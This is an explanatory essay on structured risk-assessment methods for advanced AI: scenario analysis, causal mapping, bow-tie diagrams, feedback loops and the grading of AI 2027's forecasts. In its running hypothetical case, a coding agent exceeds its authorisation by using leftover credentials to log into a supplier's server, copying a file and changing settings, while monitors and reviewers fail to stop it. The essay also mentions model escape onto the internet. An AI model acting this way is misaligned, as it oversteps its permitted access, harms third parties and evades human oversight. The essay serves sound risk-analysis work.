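# Structured methods for finding warning signs and controls in advanced AI risk

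## Scenario analysis and what the structured methods add to it

Structured risk analysis is a group of methods for setting out how a harm could happen, what could prevent it, and what would show that it is getting closer. Most come from fields where accidents are rare but severe, such as nuclear power and aviation, and others come from management and futures research. Since about 2016, researchers have applied them to advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and to the catastrophes such systems might cause. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) uses "catastrophic" loosely for widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global political order. Analysts can't estimate the rate of AI catastrophes of that size from past cases, so they have to reason about how one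 could happen.

Scenario analysis is the most familiar way to find warning signs and controls. A group develops several plausible futures and examines each for its risks. The method needs no mathematics and little training, but it has gaps, and each of the other methods fills one of them.

### Basic terms and a running case

Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. The EU's AI Act and *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) both use this definition. Harm is damage or loss to people, property or the environment. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a dangerous capability or an unsafe state of a system. Gipiškis and colleagues prefer the term "risk source" but note that other standards use "hazard" for essentially the same thing. They also point out that a weak safeguard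 can be a source of risk.

Discussions of AI often run hazard and risk together. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object that most published estimates measure what a model can do and stop there. A capability score belongs among the inputs to a risk estimate. It leaves out who would use the capability, against whom, and by what path harm would follow. They draw on a definition that Kaplan and Garrick proposed in 1981, in which a risk has three parts: a scenario *s*, its likelihood *p* and its consequences *x*. The whole risk of an activity is then a list of triples,

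R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}.

The triple includes the scenario along with its likelihood and severity. The scenario is useful because two risks with the same likelihood and severity may need quite different safeguards.

A control is a measure meant to make an unwanted event less likely or less harmful. Preventive controls act before the event, while mitigating controls (which Koessler and Schuett call "reactive") act after it to limit the consequences.

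An invented case helps distinguish the terms. A company uses an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, to maintain its code. One evening the agent starts acting on outside computer systems without authorisation, and nobody stops it within a day. All numbers used for this case, here and later, are illustrative.

The hazard is an agent that can find and exploit software weaknesses while it has a working network connection. The unwanted event is unauthorised activity that lasts more than a day. The harm is the resulting damage to other people, such as stolen records or a booking system that goes offline. A firewall that blocks every address not on a short list is a preventive control, and restoring the victims' data from backups is a mitigating one. An alarm that leads an engineer to cut the agent off in the third hour is also preventive, because the activity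 ends before it has lasted a day. If the analyst had defined the event as the first unauthorised action, the same alarm would be mitigating. Analysts therefore have to define the event before they sort the controls.

A leverage point is a place in a system where a small change has a large effect on the outcome. In the company, it might be the default lifetime of the agent's login credentials, since many paths to harm depend on that one setting. A warning indicator is an observable measure that analysts expect to change before the harm occurs, such as the number of times each week that the agent tries to reach addresses not on its list.

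### How a scenario analysis proceeds

Scenario analysis has many variants, but Koessler and Schuett describe a common core. A team picks an issue and a time horizon, then chooses a few driving forces, which are the events or trends that will shape the issue most. For the advanced AI market, these might include the open release of models, regulators' approach and the number of competing companies.

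The team then combines the forces. In a textbook example on the energy industry, the two forces are whether the government directs the industry or leaves it alone, and whether the supply of natural gas develops well or badly. Two forces with two states each give four scenarios. In general, *n* such forces give 2ⁿ scenarios, so ten forces give 1,024, or 59,049 if each can take three states. No team writes out that many, so some draw an event tree, which branches at each force in turn, and follow only a few branches. Others keep the two forces they consider most important and fill in a matrix of four cells.

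For the company with the agent, the two forces might be how much supervision customers expect and whether AI companies tell one another about incidents.

| | Companies share incident reports | Companies keep incidents private |
|---|---|---|
| **Customers expect a person to approve each outside action** | Staff know the common routes out. The main risk is that reviewers approve requests by habit. | Reviewers see every request but do not recognise one that caused trouble elsewhere. |
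| **Customers expect agents to work unattended** | The agent runs overnight with standing credentials. Staff close known routes quickly, and the main risk is a new one. | The agent runs overnight with the same credentials, and a route that a rival discovered last month is still open. |

Each cell then needs a story. Under Touzet and colleagues' test, a story is complete enough to analyse if it names the initiating hazard, the conditions already in place, the intermediate events in causal order, the points where a safeguard may succeed or fail, and the final harm. A story for the bottom right cell could run as follows. The agent is told to repair a failing program and finds that a supplier's server holds a file it needs. The company has let it keep credentials that happen to open that server. It logs in, copies the file and then changes settings there. A monitor sends an alert to an engineer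 who is on leave. Thirty hours later, the supplier's customers lose access to their accounts.

Touzet and colleagues use "scenario" to mean a single chain from one hazard to one harm, like the story of the supplier's server. In scenario analysis, the word means an entire possible future for the surroundings, which can contain many such chains.

In the last step of the assessment, participants discuss the risks that each future creates or makes worse, often in a separate workshop. They then use this discussion to develop strategies and emergency plans. Koessler and Schuett also suggest that AI companies build scenarios forward from emergencies, such as the theft of a model, a test showing that a model understands its own situation unusually well, or a model's escape onto the internet. One of the benefits they list is that if events keep matching a dangerous scenario, companies can treat the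 match as a warning.

### AI 2027 as a yardstick

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, is the best documented attempt to use an AI scenario in this way. It is a dated narrative of AI progress through the end of 2027, with a fictional leading company called OpenBrain. In the story, AI systems take over all coding work and then advance to superintelligence during 2027. The authors drew on extrapolated trends, war games and expert comments. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They later added a more hopeful ending that branches off from roughly the same premises.

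Unlike the matrix of four cells, *AI 2027* aimed at predictive accuracy and put nearly all its effort into one path. Lifland, a co-author, said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a vague account is more likely to be true, while a detailed one supplies definite hypotheses, even if any particular one is improbable. A story of ten steps, each with a 90% chance given the steps before it, has about a 35% chance as a whole. The year in the title was the authors' single most likely year for human-level general AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later, as they explained in a note in November 2025.

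Detail does make a scenario easier to grade. The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). In this method, a forecaster writes a concrete scenario, waits, and checks whether events are roughly following it or have gone in another direction. If events are following it, the forecaster estimates their speed relative to the scenario as a multiplier and shifts the remaining dates to match. A multiplier of 1 means that events are moving as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast.

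The graders estimated that progress on the quantitative predictions was about 65% of the scenario's pace overall, though individual predictions varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The graders considered most of the qualitative predictions on pace. One exception was the leading company's margin over its competitors, which the scenario put at three to nine months. The graders judged the real margin among American companies to be two months at most.

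In the story, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence begins 21 months after April 2025 and ends 33 months after it. Dividing both figures by the pace of 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029, which is the range the graders report. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff and arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. It comes from averaging by category. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the graders distrust those figures because 7 of the predictions concern computing power. One measure was also compared with a curve that contained an error. This measure was the length of coding task, in human working time, that AI systems complete with 80% reliability. Progress on it ran at 0.66 times the speed of the originally published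 curve, which had the error, and at 1.04 times the speed of a central trajectory from the authors' own model.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) lengthened their forecasts during 2025, then shortened them in April 2026 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) regraded the scenario and found that events were moving at 70–90% of the predicted speed, depending on the measures and the averaging. Part of the apparent acceleration may come from a change in which predictions were graded, because the three had dropped those whose dates had passed, including the one for the disappointing coding score. They also recorded clear misses. The scenario had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and they saw no sign of it. Their largest error concerned public attention to AI, though they suspected that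 they had picked a poor survey question to measure it.

METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario, rather than behind it. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of such a high figure below 4%. They now expect an AI researcher to arrive in 2027 that is so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of that outcome somewhat below 50%, and worries that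 people are starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

The August and November figures are compatible, because one averages several measures and the other follows a single measure at a single company, which METR could only narrow to between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. But anyone who wanted one answer to whether we are on the dangerous path would have concluded "somewhat behind" in summer and "ahead" in autumn. The scenario gave observers something definite to compare events with, but it didn't specify which comparison deserved the most weight.

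### What a scenario leaves open

This problem of weight arises with any story, because the causes appear in sequence and a reader cannot tell which of them the ending depends on. In the story of the supplier's server, the spare credentials, the absent engineer and the agent's readiness to log in all precede the harm. Perhaps the harm would still occur by another route if any one of them were removed, or perhaps every route depends on one of them. To find out, somebody has to draw the connections between the causes and check whether the harm still occurs when each one is removed.

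Consistency is another gap. Scenario teams are supposed to combine forces in all *consistent* ways, but Koessler and Schuett note that the method offers no guidance on how to choose or combine them. Ten forces with two possible states each form 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations, and a single impossible pairing of states rules out 256 of those combinations, or a quarter. A group that relies on discussion will catch obvious contradictions but is less likely to notice when two individually plausible states rarely occur together.

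Scenarios are also vague about controls. The supplier's story mentions an alert, but a firewall, a spending limit or a second reviewer could fit at several points, and the story does not show where a control would also protect against the most other scenarios. It does not give likelihoods either. Touzet and colleagues hold that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs between measures, and that estimates without scenarios miss parts of the risk.

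Koessler and Schuett add that there is little evidence that scenarios developed in this way come about, and that the quality of the result depends on who takes part. They conclude that companies should not treat scenarios as predictions. *AI 2027* was nevertheless an attempt at prediction, so it is welcome that its predictions have been graded, but the grading covers only one scenario and was done by the people who wrote it.

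### The methods Koessler and Schuett selected

In 2023, Koessler and Schuett looked for methods that companies building advanced AI could borrow. They started from IEC 31010:2019, an international standard on risk assessment, and added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. This produced more than 100 candidates.

They removed candidate techniques for four reasons. Some techniques, such as business impact analysis, which looks at what a disruption would cost the firm, deal only with risks to the organisation itself. Others neglect rare extremes, such as value at risk, a bank's estimate of its possible losses in normal markets. Some are meant to make people reliable at routine tasks, and many more are meant to check the reliability of hardware. Among the rest, they gave priority to techniques that can handle complex interactions, bring together people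 with different knowledge, and clarify future developments. They favoured qualitative techniques because probabilities of unprecedented events are hard to defend, though they thought quantification was worth attempting.

Ten techniques survived, with three grades of recommendation:

- **Strongly recommended:** typologies and taxonomies (ordered classifications of risks), the Delphi technique (experts answer separately, read one another's anonymous reasons and revise) and risk matrices (tables that rank risks by likelihood and consequence).
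- **Recommended:** scenario analysis, the fishbone method, causal mapping and bow-tie analysis.
- **Encouraged:** cross-impact analysis, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) and checklists.

The grades are the reviewers' judgement, not the result of a trial comparing the methods, and they reflect the effort a method takes as well as the insight it gives. For example, Koessler and Schuett describe STPA as more sophisticated than bow-tie analysis but only encourage it, because it takes a long time to learn and apply. They advise companies to start with a bow-tie diagram and use STPA for the complex issues. They also say that all ten methods together would not be sufficient, and that companies need tests of dangerous capabilities too.

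Koessler and Schuett left fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks off their list. They regarded the two kinds of tree as hardware techniques that reduce interacting technical, economic and political causes to linear chains of yes-or-no events. They thought Bayesian networks were too similar to cross-impact analysis, which they considered better at handling complex interactions. Touzet and colleagues, writing two years later, include all three methods and describe a common way to combine the trees. Analysts use an event tree to trace what happens after a starting event, and fault trees to work out how likely each safety system along the way is to fail.

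The two papers disagree less than you would expect from their lists. Koessler and Schuett accept that variations of the trees may be very useful, and they note that a bow-tie diagram contains a fault tree on its left and an event tree on its right. The papers differ on how much of the problem comes in yes-or-no form. In the running case, a tree handles well the question of whether a credential works, but it handles badly the pressure on a tired reviewer to approve the next request, because that pressure comes in degrees.

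Some of the exclusions also rest on how AI companies worked in 2023. Koessler and Schuett saw no routine task at these companies that could lead to catastrophe if an employee did it wrongly. They advised reconsidering this if staff came to oversee dangerous systems or if one AI system had to keep another in check. A reviewer who spends the day approving an AI agent's requests is doing roughly this kind of routine task.

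### Reasoning forward and backward

In scenario analysis, the analyst starts from present conditions or an initial event and asks what could follow. With a fault tree, the analyst works backward from an unwanted event to what would have to be true for it to occur. The fishbone method is the simplest backward technique. The team writes the unwanted event at the head of a diagram shaped like a fish skeleton, labels each bone with a category such as equipment, people or procedures, and keeps asking why until the answers stop being useful.

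For the company's agent, an analyst reasoning forward might begin with an expired password. The agent cannot reach a file, looks for another way in, and finds a colleague's credentials in an old log. Continuing from there may lead to a harm that nobody had listed. An analyst reasoning backward begins with the agent still active on an outside server after a full day. This requires both a way out and a failure to notice the agent or to stop it. Reliably closing off the way out, or reliably noticing and stopping the agent in time, is therefore enough to prevent the event. Forward reasoning is better at finding unexpected outcomes, while backward reasoning is better at finding every route to an outcome the analyst already fears.

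Some methods don't simply work forward from causes or backward from outcomes. A bow-tie diagram does both, showing the causes and consequences of a single event. A causal map can include feedback loops. STPA works backward from losses, but it examines how a system is supervised as well as which parts might fail.

| Method | Question | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | Which futures are plausible, and what risks does each contain? | Driving forces and their possible states | A few written futures, with risks for each |
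| Causal map | Which events or conditions influence which others? | Events and conditions that a group proposes | A diagram of influences and its most connected points |
| Feedback-loop diagram | Which changes amplify or dampen themselves? | A causal map with the direction of each effect | Loops and candidate leverage points |
| Cross-impact analysis | How would each event change the likelihood of every other? | Expert estimates for each pair of events | A matrix, and sets of events that fit together |
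| Fault tree | Which combinations of causes produce one unwanted event? | The event and its possible causes | The smallest combinations that are enough to cause it |
| Event tree | What follows as each safeguard works or fails? | One starting event and the safeguards in order | A set of possible outcomes |
| Bow-tie diagram | Which controls stand before and after the event? | Causes, consequences and existing controls | A picture of the controls and the gaps between them |
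| STPA | How could the supervision of a system lead to harm? | A model of who or what controls each process | Unsafe control actions and their causes |
| Bayesian network | How likely is each item, given what is known about the others? | A causal diagram with conditional probabilities | Probabilities that change with new evidence |

One method's output often serves as another's input. Koessler and Schuett suggest using a causal map to find interactions that a scenario exercise missed, then carrying the map's causes and consequences into a bow-tie diagram. In the running case, the matrix of four futures would supply the unattended agent and the lack of communication between companies. A causal map would connect them to the long-lived credentials, and a bow-tie diagram would show whether any control stands between those credentials and the supplier's server.

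## Causal maps of the steps towards advanced AI

A group can draw a causal map to find out which causes a scenario's ending depends on. *Visible thinking* (Bryson, Ackermann and colleagues, 2004) defines a causal map as a diagram of words and arrows in which the arrows show causal links among ideas and actions. The method developed in management research, where consultants used it to help executives agree on what their problem was.

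Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, applied causal mapping to AI capabilities. They wanted to find advances that would make many others possible, because achieving one would give early warning of those that might follow. Enough time has passed to compare their map with what has happened since.

### How a group builds a map

Koessler and Schuett describe causal mapping in four steps. A group lists events connected with an issue, clusters related ones, draws arrows to show which influence which, and then looks for patterns in the whole map, such as central items and feedback loops. Their example comes from *Systemic risk elicitation* (Ackermann, Howick and colleagues, 2014) and concerns a project to connect renewable energy to a local electricity grid. The events included missed deadlines, a rise in energy prices and tenants who did not sign up, and the clusters were suppliers,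 tenants and project management. The map showed that all three events led to higher project costs, which a list of separate risks would not have shown.

Much of the skill is in making the list. *Getting Started with Cognitive Mapping* (Ackermann, Eden and Cropper, 1993) advises the mapper to cut a person's account into phrases of no more than 10 to 12 words, keep the person's own language, and ask what the opposite of each phrase is. Suppose an engineer at the company with the AI agent says that the passwords last a year because otherwise one expires at night and the repair stops. The mapper would split this into separate items and ask what the alternative to a year is. If the engineer answers "an hour", the item becomes "passwords last a year rather than an hour", which suggests a control.

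Beginners tend to write an idea down again each time the speaker rephrases it. Ackermann and colleagues recommend writing it once and attaching all the arrows to that item, so that a quick look shows which points the speaker dwelt on. The mapper has to check, though, that the speaker means the same thing each time.

In *Using Causal Mapping in the Analysis of Semi-structured Interviews*, Pyrko and Dörfler call one person's map a "cognitive map" and use "causal map" only for one that combines several people's views. A researcher can interview people separately and merge their maps, or a group can build a shared map in a meeting. The shared map helps people dispute an item without disputing the colleague who added it. Mapping software can also hide who proposed what. Koessler and Schuett suggest that this anonymity might ease worries about business secrets when experts from rival AI companies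 work together. The exercise still needs a facilitator, and Koessler and Schuett consider it somewhat challenging to run.

Two competent mappers can produce different maps from the same account, and Ackermann and colleagues accept that no map is definitive. The arrows record what people believe about causes. Agreeing on an arrow makes a group's belief explicit, which helps others test it, but doesn't show that the belief is correct.

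### Reading a map by its arrows

Suppose the company's staff agree on a map with seven items and nine arrows. Pressure to finish repairs quickly leads managers to issue credentials that last a year, to run the agent overnight, and to tolerate reviewers who approve requests by habit. The long-lived credentials and the careless approvals both help the agent get into an outside server. Because the agent runs overnight, an alert goes unanswered. The last three arrows lead to the unwanted event from the agent's access to the server, the unanswered alert, and the long-lived credentials, which still work the next morning.

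| Item | Arrows out | Arrows in |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to finish repairs quickly | 3 | 0 |
| Credentials last a year | 2 | 1 |
| Agent runs overnight | 1 | 1 |
| Reviewers approve by habit | 1 | 1 |
| Agent gets into an outside server | 1 | 2 |
| Alert goes unanswered | 1 | 1 |
| Unauthorised activity lasts more than a day | 0 | 3 |

An item's outgoing arrows lead to what it enables, and its incoming arrows come from what it depends on. Pressure to finish repairs has the most outgoing arrows, so a manager who wanted to affect much of the map at once would start there. The unwanted event has the most incoming arrows, so somebody could intervene in several places.

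These counts depend on how finely the group divides the items. If somebody replaces "credentials last a year" with three items, one each for the code store, the cloud account and the supplier's server, the pressure to finish repairs has five outgoing arrows instead of three, although nothing at the company has changed. Somebody could also split the pressure into customers' deadlines, which explain the overnight running and the hasty approvals, and managers' dislike of interruptions, which explains the credentials. The most important item on the map would then become two items, one with two arrows and the other with one. A beginner who writes down one idea three times distorts the counts in the same way by accident.

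Counting arrows can also miss that a cause is necessary. "Agent gets into an outside server" has one outgoing arrow, the same as the reviewers' bad habit. But unless the agent gets in, there is no unauthorised activity to prolong, however many alerts go unanswered. The map doesn't show this, because the three arrows into the unwanted event look the same. A group can label the arrows to show which causes are necessary, or move on to a fault tree, in which the analyst has to say whether causes are alternatives or must occur together.

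Eden, Ackermann and Cropper (1992) wrote in *The analysis of cause maps* that there is arguably no general way to analyse such maps. People draw them by different conventions, and the meaning of an analysis depends on the study's purpose and the theory behind the diagram. A count of arrows is informative only if the arrows all mean the same thing and the items are roughly similar in size.

### Cremer and Whittlestone's method

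Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, compared warning signs in AI to the canaries that gave miners early warning of bad air. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, his canaries were AI systems that formulate their own learning problems, fully autonomous driving, and conversational systems that can answer complex queries. Such conversational systems have since become common. But Etzioni's list does not show causal links, so when one canary appears, a reader cannot tell from the list which advances should follow.

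Cremer and Whittlestone considered the limits of two other kinds of work, expert surveys and projects that track AI progress. Surveys collect predictions of when some milestone will arrive, but the answers vary widely and do not reveal why the experts disagree or what would change their minds. Tracking projects measure many things without identifying which of them matter most for later developments. A map of dependencies might provide this missing information. An early version of the proposal, *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), won the best paper award at a workshop on evaluating progress in AI.

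The method starts from an event that somebody has already chosen, such as a research breakthrough or the automation of a type of work. It has three steps.

1. **Experts name milestones towards the event.** Cremer and Whittlestone want people from many disciplines, including developmental psychologists and specialists in animal cognition as well as machine learning researchers. They also want questions that each expert is equipped to answer. A machine learning researcher has no special knowledge of the path to human-level AI but does know where today's methods fail. The organisers turn each of these limitations into a milestone by asking what overcoming it would look like. Ideally, interviews produce the first list and a survey of a much larger group then checks it.
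2. **Experts map the dependencies.** At a minimum, an arrow from A to B means that progress on A will allow further progress on B. The group may choose a stricter meaning, for example that A is necessary for B. Experts either draw maps alone and merge them in a moderated discussion, or draw one together and vote where they cannot agree. Cremer and Whittlestone allow numbers on the arrows but warn that, for very broad questions, these may convey false certainty.
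3. **The group picks out the canaries.** A milestone qualifies if many arrows lead out of it to other prerequisites of the event. It also qualifies if it is a bottleneck, meaning that the path to some highly significant milestone runs through it and there is no way round. The group has to decide how many arrows count as many. Cremer and Whittlestone lean towards a generous standard, since they would rather monitor some false alarms than miss a real one.

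The bottleneck rule partly corrects the weakness of counting arrows, because it can identify an item with only one arrow if everything later depends on that item. But to apply the rule, the group has to know that no other route exists, which is hard to establish for a technology nobody has built yet.

Cremer and Whittlestone argue that we can expect canaries because capabilities tend to arrive in sequence, with a few of them unlocking many others. One of their examples is musical protolanguage, which some researchers think made grammar possible in human evolution. Another is multi-layered networks and the procedure used to train them, which arguably led to unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. People identified both examples in hindsight, but anyone using the method has to identify such capabilities in advance.

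Once a group has identified its canaries, regulators and researchers can track publications about them and invite forecasts of when they will arrive. Cremer and Whittlestone also want canaries to start public debate, because a specific advance gives citizens something definite to assess while they can still influence how companies use it. Cremer and Whittlestone call their method a prototype and deliberately leave it loosely specified so that others can adapt it to the event they care about.

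### Two illustrations

One of Cremer and Whittlestone's illustrations, which they describe but did not carry out, concerns harm to democracy from language models. They ask what technical progress would make it cheaper or easier to manipulate voters. They would begin by interviewing people who run online political campaigns, who know what still holds them back. One plausible answer is that voters leave a conversation once they realise they are talking to a bot, in which case better language processing would remove a bottleneck. A workshop of machine learning researchers, developmental linguists and evolutionary biologists would then map the language skills that a convincing bot needs, and look for skills that lead to many others or that have no substitute. The workshop might choose, for example, sentiment analysis, the automatic recognition of attitudes in text.

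The other illustration includes a map. The chosen event is high-level machine intelligence, which Cremer and Whittlestone define as AI that performs at the level of an average adult on the key cognitive measures required for economically relevant tasks. The milestones came from an earlier study by Cremer, in which 25 experts from fields including computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience said what they thought was keeping machine learning from this level. An appendix lists 34 limitations, from common sense and grammar to conscious perception. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map's arrows themselves, without the experts, and describe the result as "far from definitive".

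They picked three candidate canaries from this map:

- **Representation:** the ability to form abstract, discrete and disentangled representations of an input, so that a system can separate its parts and reuse them. They expected flexible memory to depend on it, along with grammar, mathematical reasoning and the forming of concepts.
- **Flexible memory:** the ability to keep knowledge in a form that the system can find again and use in new tasks.
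- **Positing unobservables:** the ability to use concepts that do not appear in the visual features of a scene, such as number or intention. On the map, this depends on forming abstract concepts and in turn supports reasoning about causes.

They explain every arrow for flexible memory. One leads into it and five lead out.

| Arrow | Reason |
|---|---|
| Representation → flexible memory | Raw input is too large to store as it comes, so a system needs a compressed and abstract version. |
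| Flexible memory → reinterpretation | To revise an old conclusion in the light of new information, a system has to retrieve it and alter it. |
| Flexible memory → learning from dynamic data | When the data keep changing, a system has to store, retrieve and modify what it had before. |
| Flexible memory → continual learning | The same reason applies to learning over a long period. |
| Flexible memory → brittle environments | When rewards come long after actions, a system has to remember what it did and keep updating its best guess about what works. |
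| Flexible memory → analogical reasoning | To compare a new situation with an old one, a system has to retrieve a representation of the old one. |

The count of five depends on how the items are divided. Learning from dynamic data and continual learning have the same justification and nearly the same definition in the appendix, so a group that merged them would count four. Representation, by contrast, is a single item on the map, but the appendix lists representation, variable binding and disentanglement separately. A map that kept them apart might have spread the arrows over three less conspicuous items. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that several milestones look closely related and expect research to show which are separate.

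Later readers can easily overstate this. Koessler and Schuett write that Cremer and Whittlestone "found" that these three capabilities may be particularly crucial, but Cremer and Whittlestone had produced hypotheses that they wanted a wider range of experts to validate.

### The candidate signs in 2025 and 2026

None of the three candidates came with a test or a threshold. Anyone who checks them now has to choose a test, and the conclusion depends heavily on which one they choose.

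The representation sign appears to have been met, judging by its expected consequences. Language models routinely write grammatical prose, and in July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. If grammar and mathematical reasoning depend on this capability, the models must already have it. But this inference assumes that the map's arrows are correct, so the same evidence cannot also confirm them. To check the sign directly, researchers would have to look inside a model and decide whether its representations are disentangled enough, and Cremer and Whittlestone set no threshold for this. If observers can recognise the sign only by its consequences, it also gives them no warning of those consequences.

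The evidence that models can posit unobservables is similar but fits the definition less closely. Coding agents routinely infer hidden faults from visible symptoms when they debug programs, so the capability seems to be present in text and code. However, the definition refers to visual scenes, and skill at debugging does not show that a model perceives number or intention in a picture.

Flexible memory is the hardest to judge. The best evidence for it is that AI systems now complete much longer tasks, in which they have to keep track of what they did earlier. METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, although a later correction lowered recent values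 by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its current tasks can measure reliably. These results suggest progress on the ability to act when rewards come late, one of the five milestones that the map places after flexible memory. They don't fully establish it, because the milestone also requires an environment without clear signals of success, and tasks that a tester can score have a clear standard.

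Language models typically do not learn continually, because their weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same from one conversation to the next. Agents work around this by writing notes to a file and reading them later. The appendix describes flexible memory as storing reusable information in a format that a system can retrieve and update, and a file of notes fits that wording. The experts may well have meant something inside the network, since Cremer had asked them about the limits of machine learning methods. Flexible memory either arrived some time ago or is still missing, depending on which meaning an observer adopts.

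It is therefore difficult to say whether progress came in the mapped order. Broadly, fluent language did come before long stretches of independent work, as one would expect if representation comes before memory and memory before action in difficult environments, but many other maps would have predicted the same. The finer order cannot be tested because nobody can date the three canaries. If an arrow from A to B means only that A allows further progress on B, which is the least the method requires, then B can advance first without contradicting the map. Cremer and Whittlestone make a stronger claim about flexible memory, treating it, for instance, as a requirement for continual learning, though only as an initial hypothesis. A system that learned continually without flexible memory would refute that arrow, but observers would first have to agree on what flexible memory is.

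The record also suggests a route that the map leaves out, which is to overcome a limitation by spending more. One of the listed limitations is scalability, the ability to handle more without disproportionately more data, model size or computing power. AI companies have made much of their progress since 2021 by paying for more of all three. A limitation is not a bottleneck as long as companies can afford to overcome it this way. Such spending also tends to improve many capabilities at once, so the gaps between milestones, on which any early warning depends, may be small.

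More recently, researchers who answered a related question chose signs that are much easier to check. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about automating AI research, held about five months after METR formalised its measure of task length. In 22 of the transcripts, researchers discussed milestones or evidence that would considerably change their view. Coding ability came up eight times, often in connection with METR's measure. One participant would be impressed by 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. How much AI speeds up researchers' work came up three times, and one participant named a tenfold increase as the point to look for.

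Cremer and Whittlestone's canaries would have been more useful if they were expressed as something an observer can measure, such as lines of correct code. But these interviews produced a list, as Etzioni's article had. Coding was mentioned eight times, which indicates how often participants thought of it but not what further advances it would make possible. Two participants also named a sign that would affect all the others: AI companies keeping their best models to themselves to gain an advantage in research. Outsiders would then be measuring older models, so every public indicator would lag behind the companies' actual progress.

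### Lead time and expertise

Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge the main weakness of their method. A canary is useful only if it arrives some time before the milestones that depend on it, but in some cases it could lead to very rapid progress and leave little time to prepare. The map's arrows don't show how much time separates milestones, so two that are a month apart look the same as two that are ten years apart. They suggest that future maps include estimates of timing, so that a group can favor canaries that leave time to act.

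They are also unsure who counts as an expert. A large and varied group should produce a more robust map, but it is harder to organise, so organisers will be tempted to use a small group of similar people. The method gives citizens a say only after experts have found the canaries, and Cremer and Whittlestone think closer interaction between citizens and experts could work better. Somebody also has to choose the event before the mapping begins. The method gives no guidance on this, but they suggest that people who would be affected by AI could help.

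They also raise two possible harms. A wrong map could draw attention to an unimportant line of research and away from a dangerous one. A good map could help people reach advanced AI sooner by showing which advances make others possible. They reply to the first concern that the realistic alternative is either not trying to govern AI in advance or relying on individual scholars' ad hoc estimates, which they expect to be wrong more often than a group's structured judgement. That is plausible, but they offer no evidence for it and say that only trials can show how accurate the method is. They judge that the benefits of public deliberation outweigh the risk of speeding up research.

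The signs that researchers named in the 2026 interviews make the problem of lead time worse. If AI made researchers ten times as productive, that would be a milestone on the map, but it would also shorten the wait for every later milestone. It might even cause the next increase in productivity, which the map could only show with a feedback loop.

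## Feedback loops and leverage points

If one gain in researchers' productivity brings the next one sooner, a causal map of AI progress needs a feedback loop, a chain of arrows that leads back to its starting point. A causal loop diagram is a causal map that includes such loops and marks the direction of each effect. It is a tool of system dynamics, the study of how feedback and delay shape change over time, which Jay Forrester developed at MIT in the 1950s.

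### Signs and delays

A plus sign on an arrow means that the two items it connects move in the same direction, other things being equal, and a minus sign means that they move in opposite directions. A loop is amplifying if it has an even number of minus signs, including zero, and dampening if it has an odd number. Each minus sign reverses the direction of a change, so after an even number of reversals the change comes back in its original direction and adds to itself. After an odd number, it comes back reversed and partly cancels itself.

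The company with the AI agent might have these two loops:

- **Amplifying:** reliance on the agent →(+) requests for approval →(−) time per request →(−) approvals by habit →(+) speed of repairs →(+) reliance on the agent.
- **Dampening:** reliance on the agent →(+) requests for approval →(−) time per request →(−) approvals by habit →(+) unauthorised actions that staff discover →(−) reliance on the agent.

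The amplifying loop has two minus signs and the dampening loop has three. "Amplifying" describes how the loop works and doesn't mean that the result is bad. If managers started to rely on the agent less, reviewers would have more time, repairs would slow down, and managers would rely on the agent even less.

The delay in a feedback loop matters as much as its sign. In the newsletter *Untangled*, Charley Johnson explains dampening loops with an example from Donella Meadows's book *Thinking in Systems*, in which a tired person drinks coffee to close the gap between actual and desired energy. Johnson sometimes overshoots with a third cup in the afternoon, then has no more until the level comes back down. Caffeine takes a while to work, so it is easy to keep drinking after having had enough. At the company, the delay is the time before anyone discovers an unauthorised action. Until then, only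 the amplifying loop affects the managers' decisions.

### The strength of a loop

Suppose managers give the agent ten extra tasks a week, and each turn of the amplifying loop returns 80% of the change. The ten tasks lead to eight more, then 6.4 more, and so on. If *g* is the fraction that returns each time, the total change, as a multiple of the first, is

T = 1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g).

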